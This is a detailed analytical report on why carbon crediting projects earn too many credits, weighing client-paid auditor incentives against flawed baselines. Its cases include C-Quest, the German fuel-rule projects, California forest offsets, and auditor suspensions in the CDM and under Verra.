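Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined the best available studies of different project types. They used an AI-assisted tool to screen 64,993 studies, added others they already knew or found by further searching, and checked the full texts by hand. To qualify, a study had to estimate reductions by experiment or by comparison with a credible alternative, such as similar land without a project or values from published research. Two researchers independently extracted the figures.

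The review included 14 studies covering 2,346 carbon projects. The researchers also reviewed 51 studies of similar work done without carbon credits, but did not use them to calculate the results. They estimated that about 16% of the 972 million credits covered represented real emission reductions and that the other 812 million did not.

| Project type | Estimated share of credits that was real |
|---|---|
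| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% |
| Cookstoves | 11% |
| Destruction of sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destruction of HFC-23 | 68% |

The two zeros are partly a convention, because Probst and colleagues counted reductions as zero when studies found no statistically significant effect. A real effect could have been too small or too variable to detect. The wind figure comes from a single study, which found no significant evidence that Chinese wind farms with CDM support were less profitable than those without it. Probst and colleagues left out the Indian wind study by Calel and colleagues because it identifies only the most obvious non-additional farms and so doesn't estimate how many credits were real.

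HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. A factory can measure how much of it goes into an incinerator. But according to research cited by Calel and colleagues, some Chinese and Russian factories made extra refrigerant to create more HFC-23 and earn credits for destroying it. The credits were worth much more than the refrigerant. Even with accurate measurements of the destroyed gas, an auditor could not tell how much a factory would have produced without the credits.

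The 16% figure can't be applied to the whole market, because the projects it covers account for 19% of credits issued by the main programs. Probst and colleagues found no qualifying studies of several other project types, including landfill gas. The synthesis also isn't fully independent of the research it combines, since West, Haya and Gill-Wiehl worked on both. The cookstove estimate comes almost entirely from the study of 51 projects.

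*Carbon credit markets*, a 2025 review from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, finds that projects meant to remove carbon by planting trees or managing soil also overestimate how much they store. Switching from credits for avoided emissions to credits for removals therefore won't necessarily solve over-crediting.

### Falsified data at C-Quest

Developers can receive too many credits just by following permissive rules. Fraud means deliberately giving the auditor or the crediting program false information.

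US authorities brought such a case against executives of C-Quest Capital, a Washington developer that ran cookstove projects in Africa and Southeast Asia. In October 2024 federal prosecutors announced criminal charges against its founder and former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and another former executive, Tridip Goswami. The prosecutors alleged that the scheme brought the company carbon credits worth tens of millions of dollars and an investment of more than $100 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued Newcombe the same day. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) covers conduct from at least 2019 to around December 2023.

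The former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, as The Edge Singapore reported. Prosecutors did not charge the company, because it had reported the alleged wrongdoing itself and cooperated. The CFTC settled its own cases against the company and Steele, according to Bracewell's *CFTC, DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025).

In December 2024 a judge delayed the trial of Newcombe and Goswami because Newcombe was undergoing cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). In August 2025 the judge declined a government request to speed up the case against Newcombe (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). The charges against both men were still unproven.

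C-Quest directly hired and paid the accredited auditors who validated the design of several of its projects and verified their results. Transparency International U.S. notes that these auditors neither detected nor reported any irregularities. They may not have known about the falsification. An auditor who only checks a developer's arithmetic against its survey records will find nothing wrong if someone has altered the records consistently. To catch this, the auditor would have to visit a sample of households, chosen without the developer's help, and compare their answers with the records.

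### Chinese projects under German fuel rules

In the German case, the auditors themselves came under suspicion. Germany requires suppliers to reduce the emissions of the fuels they sell. For several years, suppliers could meet part of this requirement by buying certificates for cuts in emissions from oil and gas production, known as upstream emission reductions. A typical project captured gas that an oil field had been burning off. The German Environment Agency approved the projects and issued the certificates, relying on reports from private auditors.

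Many of the projects were in China, where the agency could not easily inspect them. In 2024 German journalists reported that some of the supposed installations did not exist or had been running before the projects began. Both problems were visible on the ground, and in some cases on satellite images, unlike errors in a forecast of profits or deforestation.

The auditors had signed reports validating the projects and verifying their reductions. In July 2024, Berlin prosecutors searched offices in a fraud investigation of 17 people, including managers and employees of auditing firms. They suspected the 17 of deceiving the agency about the projects, but the allegations had not been proved in court. The German government closed the scheme to new projects that summer.

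## Auditor incentives or unmeasurable baselines: what caused the failures

Auditors approved the rainforest, wind, cookstove and rice projects that earned worthless credits. One explanation is that they were lenient because developers paid them. Another is that no auditor could have done much better, because the rules let developers choose a baseline that nobody could check. Having someone else pay the auditors should reduce the number of bad credits they approve if payment was the cause, but not if the rules were.

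Comparing client-paid auditors with auditors paid by someone else would test whether incentives caused the failures. Researchers in Gujarat did this for factory pollution, which an inspector can measure. Carbon markets offer little to compare, and the evidence there is indirect, because developers in most crediting programs hire and pay validation and verification bodies (VVBs) directly, as the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) notes.

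### The 95-project review

In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, a Science editorial backed by a longer report, Giles and Coglianese (2025) looked at who had audited 95 Verra projects that Verra or published research had already identified as seriously over-credited. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice, or distributed cookstoves.

The 95 projects had gone through 305 audits, or about three each. Of Verra's 33 approved auditors, 21 (64%) had taken part in at least one of these audits. The 64% is a share of all approved auditors, including those who never worked on any of the 95 projects. Mongabay first reported that two-thirds of the auditors who worked on the projects had missed the flaws, and later corrected this.

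Coglianese said on a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast that the aim was to find out whether one or two careless firms were behind the scandals. With 21 firms involved, that explanation is hard to believe, so expelling a few auditors would not have solved the problem. Several firms also sometimes approved the same flawed project. Giles said on the same podcast that four auditors approved the Kariba project in Zimbabwe, which received up to 30 times the credits it deserved, and that all four were still auditing.

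The review can't show how often auditors fail, because the researchers chose projects that had already gone wrong. An auditor with one bad project among 200 counts the same as an auditor with nothing but bad projects. Even a good firm could easily end up on the list. If a firm did 2% of the market's work and each of the 95 projects picked one auditor at random, the firm would have about an 85% chance of auditing at least one of them.

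The review also cannot show that payment caused the failures. Developers paid both the 21 auditors on the list and the 12 who weren't on it, so there is no comparison group of auditors they didn't pay. Permissive rules would have produced the same pattern, since every auditor who applied a bad methodology correctly would have approved the inflated credits. Giles and Coglianese describe their data only as consistent with a structural problem. For the claim that payment biases auditors, they rely on experiments and studies from other fields.

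### Verra's reply

Verra answered within days and gave a different explanation for each type of project. For the cookstove projects, it blamed alleged fraud by the former chief executive of C-Quest. For the rice projects, it acknowledged "real concerns" about certain VVBs and noted that it had suspended four of them. For the forest projects, it blamed old methodologies that it was already replacing, and said that the research Giles and Coglianese cited had not found fault with the auditors.

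Verra also calculated that four auditors had carried out most of the validations in which researchers had found problems, and that the 95 projects were less than 4% of all those validated under its main program. The first figure is compatible with the count of 21, which includes every firm involved in any of the 305 audits, but it doesn't show that the four firms were worse than the rest. A few firms often do most of the carbon auditing. According to the ICVCM, ten firms carried out about 99% of CDM verifications in a recent reporting period. If the four firms did most of Verra's validations, they would have done most of the bad ones too. Verra did not give their share of all validations in its reply, and that figure would settle the matter.

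Verra argued that the party seeking certification usually pays for the audit, whether it concerns accounts, food safety or the environment, and asked, "Who else would?" In its view, oversight of auditors matters more than who pays them.

Giles and Coglianese replied in a post that REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reprints. They pointed out that a conflict of interest does not disappear just because it is common, and that Verra had not denied that the conflict exists. They also argued that carbon auditors are unusually prone to bias because so much of their work depends on judgement. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit.

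They dismissed Verra's explanations for the individual failures, writing that why the projects were over-credited "isn't the point", because auditors signed off anyway. That is a fair answer to anyone who says auditing guarantees a credit, since it doesn't matter to the buyer whether the guarantee failed because of fraud, weak rules or a lenient auditor. But the cause matters a great deal to anyone choosing a remedy.

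### What auditors say their job is

The auditors' trade association, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB), published its own rebuttal, which Carbon Pulse covered on 1 August in *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025). The IAVVB accused Giles and Coglianese of selective sampling and of misunderstanding what validation and verification bodies (VVBs) do. It said VVBs assess whether a project conforms to the methodology and the program's rules, and issuing credits is "the responsibility of the program operator".

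The complaint about sampling is weak, because the longer report states that the 95 projects are not meant to be representative. The argument about the auditor's role is stronger, and the ICVCM working group on VVBs described that role similarly.

Giles and Coglianese answered that the industry has led buyers to expect more. They cited descriptions of auditors as the "backbone" of credit integrity and Verra's statement that auditors ensure a project's climate impacts are real. Giles added in the podcast that Verra had recently criticised auditors for missing problems that the methodology did not require them to look for.

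If the IAVVB is right, buyers never get an independent opinion on whether their credits are real, because the VVB checks only conformity and the program responsible for the credits earns a fee on each one. The VVB's narrow role also doesn't excuse every bad audit. Many of the rules require auditors to judge whether an assumption is appropriate or a source reliable, so an auditor who accepts a poor assumption has not checked conformity properly.

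### California's forest averages

California's forest program is a useful test because auditors did not control the number that mattered most. The state's cap-and-trade program lets polluters cover part of their emissions with offsets, most of which come from forests. Forest owners earn these offsets mainly by promising better management, such as letting trees grow longer between harvests.

These owners receive a large batch of credits at the start. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the program, compares the carbon in the forest today with the average amount that would remain over the next 100 years if the owner logged it as the baseline describes. To stop owners from claiming that they would have razed the forest, CARB sets a floor under the baseline, called common practice, which is the average carbon in supposedly similar forests in the region. Leaving aside smaller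 adjustments, the calculation is

upfront credits = carbon at the start − baseline, where the baseline ≥ the regional average

Owners earn the most credits by setting the baseline at the lowest level allowed, the regional average. In their research summary *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (2021), Badgley, Freeman and colleagues report that about 90% of projects set it at or within 5% of that level. One developer's documents describe using mathematical optimisation to get as close as possible. The regional average therefore almost entirely determined how many credits a project received.

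The full study, *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022), found that these averages combined very different forests. In the Southern Cascades, mixed conifer forests in the wet western part hold an average of 150.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre. CARB pooled them with two drier areas, which lowered the regional average to 121.8 tonnes. The owner of 10,000 typical acres in the west could therefore claim about 287,000 credits just because the trees grew in a wetter place. Most of the region's projects are in that western part.

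To measure the effect, Badgley and colleagues digitised the records of 65 projects that had received 102 million upfront credits. They matched the tree species in each project to US Forest Service plots of the same forest type in the same region, and used those plots to calculate a new floor. They then reran CARB's own formula and estimated that the projects had received 30 million credits too many, or 29% of the total (90% confidence interval 20% to 38%).

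The most striking case was a New Mexico project whose forest was mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine. The rules let it enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which CARB had set the floor at zero. It earned 4.4 million upfront credits, but the researchers concluded that it should have received none because it held less carbon than the average for similar forests.

A stricter auditor could not have prevented this. Outside verifiers checked the carbon measurements, and CARB checked that the project had followed the protocol. Both could have done their jobs perfectly with the same result. Danny Cullenward, who co-wrote the study, told the climate news outlet Drilled that when methodologies are weak, verification is "effectively window dressing" whether or not the auditor does a good job.

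But the California case doesn't fit the unmeasurable-baseline explanation neatly either. The researchers gave every owner the benefit of the doubt by assuming they would have logged without credits, so they didn't have to guess what each owner would have done. The flaw was in an average that anyone could have tested against public data, but nobody was required to test it before the state issued tens of millions of credits.

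CARB rejected the findings in a letter that ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations* answers point by point. CARB called the study's standard "a paper theory" and argued that any carbon above its baseline is additional and that courts had upheld its method. The claim about additionality assumes that the baseline is right, which is the point in dispute. The court rulings show that the method is lawful, but not that its averages are representative.

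The study has weaknesses. Forest Service plots are sparse in Alaska, where CARB issued more than 9.5 million credits in one area based on 79 plots. The researchers also classified forests by the trees growing there now, which can be misleading where past logging removed the most valuable species. In three northern California projects, this probably led them to find under-crediting where there was little or none, so correcting it would raise the estimate of over-crediting.

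The Clean Air Task Force (CATF, 2025) judged the current protocol less harshly. It rated the 100-year monitoring period as robust and the risk assessment as weak, and concluded that the protocol can produce high-quality credits but needs stricter requirements. CARB plans to update the protocol.

### Strict and lenient auditors

The rules alone don't seem to explain the failures, because the choice of auditor appears to have made a large difference in Joint Implementation, a United Nations offset program for countries with emissions caps under the Kyoto Protocol. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of research on offsets, describes an analysis of a random sample of the program's projects. Bureau Veritas had audited the projects behind 78% of the program's credits. Of the sampled projects it approved, 77% made implausible claims of additionality, compared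 with 12% of those approved by other auditors.

The gap narrows if one includes claims that the analysis considered merely questionable, but remains wide, at 94% versus 58%. Bureau Veritas also gained market share over time, as one would expect if clients preferred a lenient auditor.

However, clients chose and paid the stricter auditors too, so payment alone can't explain the difference. Countries could also write their own rules for approving projects, and about 97% of the credits were issued without international review. If Bureau Veritas worked mostly in countries with looser rules, those rules would explain some of the gap. The comparison is still the best sign in the carbon credit record that auditors had discretion and that some used it badly.

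### Errors in rules, judgement and data

Some errors were in the rules themselves, some came from judgements the rules left open, and some came from false data. The ICVCM working group considered it essential to distinguish the limits of a methodology from poor work by a VVB, because the two problems call for different responses.

An independent auditor could not have stopped the errors in the rules, such as California's regional averages, the outdated default values for firewood in cookstove projects, and California's treatment of leakage. The state's rules put leakage at 20% of the reduction in harvesting, while Romm and colleagues cite research suggesting 80% or more. If an owner keeps 1,000 tonnes in the forest by harvesting less, a 20% deduction leaves 800 credits and an 80% deduction leaves 200. Even an auditor paid by the state would have to apply the 20%, and could complain about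 the rule but would have no grounds to reject the project.

Crediting programs may adopt bad rules for financial reasons, since they compete for developers and the issuance fees they bring. But public control of a program evidently doesn't guarantee sound rules, since CARB, a state regulator, adopted its regional averages from a nonprofit registry, the Climate Action Reserve.

Errors of judgement are harder to classify. They include optimistic profit forecasts for wind farms, reference regions that favoured rainforest projects and, according to Transparency International U.S., inflated assumptions about the methane that US livestock manure would otherwise have released. An independent auditor could have rejected the worst of these without fear of losing the client.

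But independence would not give the auditor the missing information. Romm and colleagues describe a study that compared CDM projects at Chinese manufacturers with data on the firms themselves. It found that projects that didn't need credits could pass even near-perfect checks on technology and baseline emissions, because firms knew far more than regulators about their own reasons for investing. An independent auditor also can't reject the developer's choice if the rules explicitly permit it. In the earlier rainforest example, the methodology allowed baselines that produced anything from 800,000 to 7.2 million credits. An auditor who thought the lowest figure was right could insist on it only if a rule required developers to choose the most plausible baseline, or a cautious one.

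The two explanations reinforce each other in these judgements, because a client gains most from a lenient auditor when several answers are defensible.

Auditors had the best chance of catching false data, because there was a fact to check, such as whether a household used its stove or an oil field had the equipment. An auditor who did not depend on the developer would have had more reason to look, but would still have needed enough time and evidence. A reporter for Drilled found an Indian project that claimed to have distributed 700,000 to 800,000 LED bulbs. Its documents listed only about 20 interviews with users and gave their location as a whole state, such as Uttar Pradesh, so those users would be hard to find no matter who paid the auditor.

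The largest measured excesses came from the rules and the choices they allowed. In the cookstove study, auditors had no grounds to object to the biggest single error, and in the rainforest projects, most of the excess arose when developers set their baselines. Independent auditors would probably have stopped only a minority of the bad credits. They would have helped most in cases like the Chinese rice fields, where auditors failed to use the available evidence.

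### Whether offsets can be repaired

Romm and colleagues conclude that many of the most popular types of offset have "intractable" quality problems. They base this partly on more than two decades of attempted reform. The CDM had more oversight than other offset programs of its time, yet its credits got worse. California then tried to avoid the CDM's mistakes by replacing developers' own claims with standard formulas. Badgley and colleagues point out that standard rules move the risk of over-crediting from the project to the protocol. Developers know their land better than the regulator does, so they can enrol the forests that the formula happens to favour.

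Weak demand for high-quality credits is another obstacle. Romm and colleagues cite an analysis of the 20 companies that retired the most credits from three large programs between 2020 and 2023, in which 87% of those credits came from project types with a high risk of over-crediting, such as rainforest protection and large renewable energy plants. As long as a doubtful credit counts for as much as a good one, a developer who submits to a stricter audit will have fewer credits to sell and may not get a higher price for them.

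The review gives a more favorable assessment of landfill gas, some clean cookstoves and some ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. It recommends that buyers concentrate on removals that store carbon durably. Companies could still pay for forest conservation and renewable energy as a contribution to climate action, without subtracting it from their own emissions. An inflated baseline would then do less harm, because nobody would use it to justify further pollution.

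Benedict Probst, who led the synthesis of carbon projects described earlier, suggested a similar order of priorities in comments to Mongabay. He would first exclude the project types that clearly don't work, and then deal with methodologies, auditing and how long the carbon stays stored. "Even if you fix the audits, you still often have flawed methodologies," he said.

"Intractable" seems right for projects whose benefit depends on what an owner privately intended to do, but it is too strong for those where the main quantities can be metered, as the smaller excess among metered cookstoves suggests. For removals that pump carbon dioxide underground, operators can also measure how much goes in, but someone still has to check. According to Romm and colleagues, a US Treasury inspector general found in 2020 that companies that had claimed nearly $900 million in tax credits for captured carbon,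 or 87% of the total, had not followed the rules on having an approved monitoring plan. At Sleipner, a Norwegian gas field that stores carbon dioxide under the North Sea, faulty equipment led to storage figures about 30% too high from 2017 to 2021. A competent auditor could have asked for the missing plans and tested the equipment.

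## Accreditation: who checks the auditors

Verra answered critics of the client-pays model by arguing that oversight of auditors matters more than who pays them. Accreditation bodies do much of that oversight, assessing the auditor rather than the forest or the carbon project. They can refuse, suspend or withdraw accreditation, and a crediting program will then normally stop accepting the auditor's work.

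### How an auditor becomes accredited

Most accreditation bodies are national organisations that apply standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies themselves. ISO/IEC 17029 sets general requirements for firms that validate and verify claims, and ISO 14065 adds requirements for those that check greenhouse gas and other environmental information.

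The ICVCM outlines the accreditation process for carbon auditors. A VVB applies for accreditation in particular sectors, such as energy or forestry, and submits documents on its organisation and procedures. Assessors then visit its office to examine how it manages quality, conflicts of interest and staff competence. They also watch the VVB carry out a real audit, called a witness audit, and read the files from one or two projects. The VVB must address any nonconformities before someone who took no part in the assessment decides whether to accredit it. Accreditation typically lasts four or five years, with further checks during that period.

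Accreditation bodies also need someone to vouch for them. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) did this through an arrangement under which its members recognised one another's accreditations. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both the IAF and the equivalent organisation for laboratories. Verra's *Validation and Verification* lists nine accreditation bodies that can accredit auditors for its main program, including ones in the United States, India, Mexico and Egypt.

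### What accreditation bodies can miss

Suppose a VVB has done 100 audits and made serious mistakes in 10 of them. If assessors pick two files at random, there is about an 81% chance that neither contains a serious mistake. Accreditation bodies can improve the odds of finding one by picking riskier projects, but the assessors still have to recognise the mistake. A witness audit is a poor test of leniency, because auditors are likely to be more careful when an assessor is watching.

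Accreditation covers a VVB's procedures and competence, not whether the projects it audits reduced emissions. A firm can therefore deserve its accreditation and still approve worthless credits under a bad methodology. Verra requires its auditors to have accreditation or an equivalent approval, so the 21 firms that audited the 95 over-credited projects in Giles and Coglianese's review presumably had one or the other.

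Crediting programs know more about the projects than accreditation bodies do, because they review the audit reports. But according to the ICVCM working group, serious problems can go unnoticed when programs and accreditation bodies don't share what they know. Accreditation bodies sometimes hear about a site visit too late to make proper use of it.

Auditors pay accreditation bodies to assess them, and they also pay Verra an annual fee. An accreditation body that drops an auditor therefore loses income, much as an auditor does when it refuses a client. If auditors can choose among several recognised bodies, a strict one could also lose business to its rivals. This pressure to be lenient may be weaker than it is among auditors, because accreditation is worth little to an auditor unless crediting programs trust it. Researchers have measured how payment affects auditors, but the argument that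 fees make accreditation bodies lenient rests on reasoning about incentives.

### Three suspensions in the CDM

The CDM combined the two kinds of oversight in its Executive Board, which decided whether to accredit auditors and whether to register the projects they had approved. A United Nations accreditation panel assessed the auditors and advised the Board. Between 2008 and 2010, the Board suspended three major auditors.

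The suspensions began with DNV, a Norwegian firm that had validated close to half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009). The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* records five nonconformities from a spot check at the firm's Oslo office in early November 2008. One official reason for the suspension was that DNV had not assigned staff with the technical expertise to evaluate projects (International Rivers' *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*).

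The Board suspended DNV at the end of November and reinstated it in February 2009. At the meeting where it reinstated DNV, the Board rejected five projects, all audited by DNV, according to *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated* by the campaign group International Rivers. If DNV had audited half of the projects before the Board, the probability that all five rejected projects would be DNV's by chance would be only about 3%. The Board may have been checking DNV's work more closely than other firms', but the rejections suggest that DNV's problems went beyond its paperwork.

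The CDM Executive Board (2009) next suspended SGS United Kingdom, on 11 September, after a spot check found six nonconformities. The SGS group had verified almost half of the emission reductions registered under the CDM, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009). The board lifted the suspension about 12 weeks later at a meeting in Copenhagen, according to the sustainable development institute IISD (2009).

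The CDM Executive Board suspended the German firm TÜV SÜD at a meeting that IISD (2010) dates to 22–26 March. Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* reported that the Board did so because the firm had approved some projects "even though it had concerns about additionality". The Board also had concerns about the qualifications of some of the firm's staff. An appeal failed, according to the Board.

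TÜV SÜD apparently noticed a problem that should have counted against these projects and approved them anyway. An auditor that feared losing clients would be expected to do the same, although the Board's finding doesn't establish the motive. A stricter methodology would not have been enough to prevent this, because the auditor already had doubts under the existing one.

The CDM Executive Board reinstated TÜV SÜD at its 55th meeting and ordered a follow-up assessment within three months. The firm was still suspended in mid-July, so the suspension lasted at least 16 weeks.

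### The cost of suspending a large auditor

None of the three firms had to stop work completely. DNV continued to validate and verify existing projects but could not submit them for registration or request credits. SGS could also continue work under existing contracts and answer questions about projects it had already submitted, according to the CDM Executive Board. TÜV SÜD was not allowed to upload new project documents for public comment, but Carbon Market Watch complained in *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension* (2010) that the firm had done so anyway for a project called Plantar.

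Such short and partial suspensions may not deter a large firm. In the earlier model, refusing a bad project cost the auditor $100,000 on average. If the auditor also earns $2 million a year in profit from new business, a 12-week suspension from taking it on would cost about $460,000, assuming all its clients waited for it to return. The auditor would then gain by approving the bad project unless the chance of a suspension was above about 22%. The suspension would cost more if clients left for good.

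A longer suspension would deter auditors more, but it would also do more harm to developers who had done nothing wrong. If the suspended auditor does 45% of the market's work, the others have to do 82% more to replace it, compared with 11% more if it does 10%. Suspending a dominant auditor is therefore much more disruptive, and a regulator may be reluctant to do it.

The CDM suspensions worried traders, but some expected only limited disruption. After DNV's suspension, Holliday expected further delays in issuing credits but described the market as robust (*DNV suspension hits CER issuance pipeline*). Analysts told Recharge that SGS's suspension could push prices up. The analyst Alessandro Vitelli told Eco-Business that by the time the Board suspended TÜV SÜD, so many projects were waiting for credits that others could take its clients' places in the queue.

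The CDM Accreditation Panel was still working on these problems in 2010. It planned to protect projects from the effects of their auditor's suspension, create additional sanctions and monitor auditors continuously instead of relying on occasional assessments.

### Assurance Services International

The forestry cases described earlier reveal more about the judgement of ASI, which accredits FSC's auditors, than about how it penalises them.

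In Ukraine, the auditors interpreted the ban on sanitary felling narrowly. ASI, their accreditation body, shared this interpretation, which FSC later rejected. Because ASI saw no mistake, it could not correct the auditors, and a threat of suspension would not have helped. The CDM's Board could more easily find fault with TÜV SÜD, because the company's approvals conflicted with its own recorded concerns.

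ASI assesses auditors, but it also set out to check the whole certified teak trade, which no auditor working for a single trader could do. Such an investigation could catch a fraud that leaves each company's own records looking consistent.

ASI's decisions also matter in carbon markets. Gold Standard accepts ASI's accreditation of an FSC auditor as one of three routes to approval, according to the ICVCM. The auditor still has to pass Gold Standard's own review of its competence and independence.

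### Verra and the rice auditors

Verra doesn't accredit auditors, but it can suspend them from its programs. Its first significant sanctions on auditors were over the 37 Chinese rice projects it rejected on 28 August 2024 (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Verra rejects China rice methane projects, sanctions companies*, 2024). A whistleblower had raised concerns about the projects, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra suspends four VVBs involved in rice carbon over-crediting scandal*.

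Verra gave the four auditors 15 days to produce a strong plan to prevent a repeat. They were China Classification Society Certification Company, China Quality Certification Center, CTI and the German firm TÜV Nord. In January 2025 Verra was still reviewing their responses (Verra's *Update on Compensation for VCU from Rejected Rice Cultivation Projects* (2025)). It suspended all four on 25 March, nearly seven months after rejecting the rice projects, because they had not done enough to keep the problems from recurring.

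The suspensions covered agriculture, forestry and other land use, along with some related programs. Verra (2025) suspended the three Chinese firms from this work worldwide, but suspended TÜV Nord only for projects in China. All four could still audit other project types they were approved for, such as energy. A narrow suspension makes sense if the auditors lacked expertise in land use, but not if a firm's wider management was at fault.

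Developers who had hired these firms had to find another auditor, though Verra extended their deadlines and waived the fee for a new review. After some developers complained, Verra agreed to review projects that had submitted all their documents before the suspension, as long as the audit team's leader had not worked on the rejected rice projects. This protected developers from some of the consequences of their auditor's failure. But Verra was treating the problem as one of individual audit teams, even though it had suspended the firms for failing to fix the underlying causes.

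Verra's list of auditors still showed all four as suspended in October 2026, more than 18 months after their suspensions began. The United Nations' suspensions of firms from the CDM lasted about three or four months.

### Auditors checking their own approvals

Another Chinese case involved some of the same auditors. In November 2024, Verra began reviewing four land-use projects after receiving a complaint that local authorities might not have authorised them and that the approval documents might be false, according to REDD-Monitor's article *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China*. REDD-Monitor names CTI and TÜV Nord as the projects' auditors.

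Verra (2025) rejected all four in December 2025 after the auditors could not confirm that the approvals were genuine. The projects had issued 4.42 million credits, and Verra said it would seek replacements for them. It also opened reviews of 35 other projects, which had issued 14.2 million credits, and planned a separate review of 10 that had issued 7.1 million before leaving its registry.

Verra told the 45 projects' own auditors to check whether the approvals existed. An auditor who found a false document might have to admit having missed it earlier. Verra had already suspended the auditors it asked about the 10 withdrawn projects. But whether an authority granted an approval is a question of fact and leaves less room for bias than a baseline does. The auditors of the four rejected projects reported that they could not confirm the approvals, though this reflected badly on their earlier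 work. Verra later reinstated eight of the projects it had put on hold.

### What Verra's scorecards show

Verra also scores auditors on their routine work, using the results of its project reviews, audits that its staff observe, sanctions and cooperation, and feedback from accreditation bodies. These scores could fill an important gap, since accreditation assessments provide little information about projects.

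Verra's *Stakeholder Update Webinar* (2025) reported that Verra approved 804 submissions to its main program in 2024 and denied 168, or 17%, while developers or auditors withdrew another 41. Verra's review is therefore more than a formality, although the figures don't include the reasons for the denials. The webinar also gave 2024 scores for 24 unnamed auditors, which ranged from 0.47 to 1.29, with 10 auditors scoring at least 1.00. Verra planned to use the scores in its risk rating of projects, which could direct more scrutiny to the weaker auditors' work.

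*Verra publishes auditor scorecards, says it’s cutting timelines amid digitalisation* (Carbon Pulse, 2026) reported that on 29 April 2026 Verra published results for named auditors, based on reviews it had completed in 2025. Readers can select a methodology and see how many submissions each auditor made under it, how many Verra returned, what percentage it approved, and how many problems its reviewers found on average. They can also look up auditors by broad category, such as land use, but Verra lists only those that performed within or above its benchmark there.

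According to Verra's *VVB Performance Monitoring Program (PMP)*, the full scorecards remain private and auditors below the benchmark do not appear in the category lists. But auditors with no completed reviews in 2025 are missing too, so a developer can't tell from an absence alone whether a firm fell below the benchmark or had no work for Verra to assess. Comparing the category and methodology views might help. An auditor that appears under a forest methodology but not in the land-use list probably fell below the benchmark.

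The benchmark also comes from the combined results of all auditors, so it identifies firms that did worse than their peers. If every auditor were too lenient in the same way, most could still meet the benchmark.

Approval rates can also make a lenient auditor look better than a strict one. Suppose one VVB accepts the inflated baselines of 10 rainforest projects, and Verra approves them all because they follow the methodology. A second VVB questions the baselines, and its clients leave before it finishes the audits. The first has a 100% approval rate, while the second doesn't appear on the scorecards because it has no completed reviews. The scorecards measure how well an auditor's work satisfies Verra's reviewers. This helps catch careless audits but can't show whether the credits were real.

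Verra presents the scorecard results partly as a way to help developers choose an auditor. A developer who wants fast approval has reason to avoid firms whose work Verra often returns, so careless auditors could lose business. But that developer has no reason to prefer an auditor who would find faults that Verra's reviewers miss. The scorecards may therefore reward auditors for being thorough about what Verra checks, but not for looking further.

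### A small pool of auditors

The ICVCM working group examined oversight across the market and published its findings in July 2026. An internal ICVCM review of 14 crediting programs had found about 80 approved VVBs, of which 11 could work for five or more programs. The work can be concentrated in far fewer firms than are approved. Ten firms carried out about 99% of recent CDM verifications. Expertise is also uneven, as only 8 of the 28 auditors accredited under the CDM could work in every sector. The shortage of local auditors is especially severe in sub-Saharan Africa.

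Some crediting programs have detailed plans for supervising this small group. Climate Action Reserve, an American program, oversees every new VVB's first project and issues a formal warning letter the third time the same problem occurs. Gold Standard closely monitors a VVB's first five engagements and gives its managers feedback every quarter.

Evidence of how well programs carry out these plans is harder to find. In its first annual review of seven programs, ICVCM (2026) found no systemic failure to meet its principles. But it could not consistently find public records of routine auditor oversight, and often the only evidence was a penalty such as a suspension. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a program that has suspended nobody has good auditors or doesn't check them closely.

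The working group recommended standard public reports on how programs oversee auditors, including how often they witness audits and refer problems to accreditation bodies. It wanted programs and accreditation bodies to share information about each VVB's workload, recurring nonconformities and serious incidents. It also recommended a shared system for reporting conflicts of interest and coordinating sanctions, so that when one program discovered a problem, the others would act on it.

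Coordinated sanctions would make it harder for a suspended auditor to keep working as usual under another program. They would also make each suspension more disruptive, because a firm that works for many programs could lose much of its business at once. The group's proposals to train and recognise more auditors therefore matter for discipline as well as speed, since a program can suspend a bad auditor more readily when others have the staff and expertise to take over.

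The group also proposed penalties that rise with the seriousness of the mistake, from a corrective action plan to suspension. If an auditor's own errors led to severe over-crediting, the program could require the auditor to redo work or help make up for the excess credits. The auditor would not be liable for errors in the methodology.

Such a penalty could be far larger than the auditor's fee. Suppose a VVB charges $50,000 to verify a million credits worth $5 each, and 10% of them were issued because of its mistake. Replacing those 100,000 credits would cost $500,000, or ten times the fee. Charging the auditor the full amount would be a strong deterrent, but some firms might leave the market or raise their fees sharply. The group warned against penalties that would make auditors even scarcer and called for the auditor to bear only a proportionate share of the cost.

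Another recommendation would stop developers from changing auditors while the first auditor still had unresolved findings. This would directly address one kind of opinion shopping, but developers could still choose a lenient auditor at the start.

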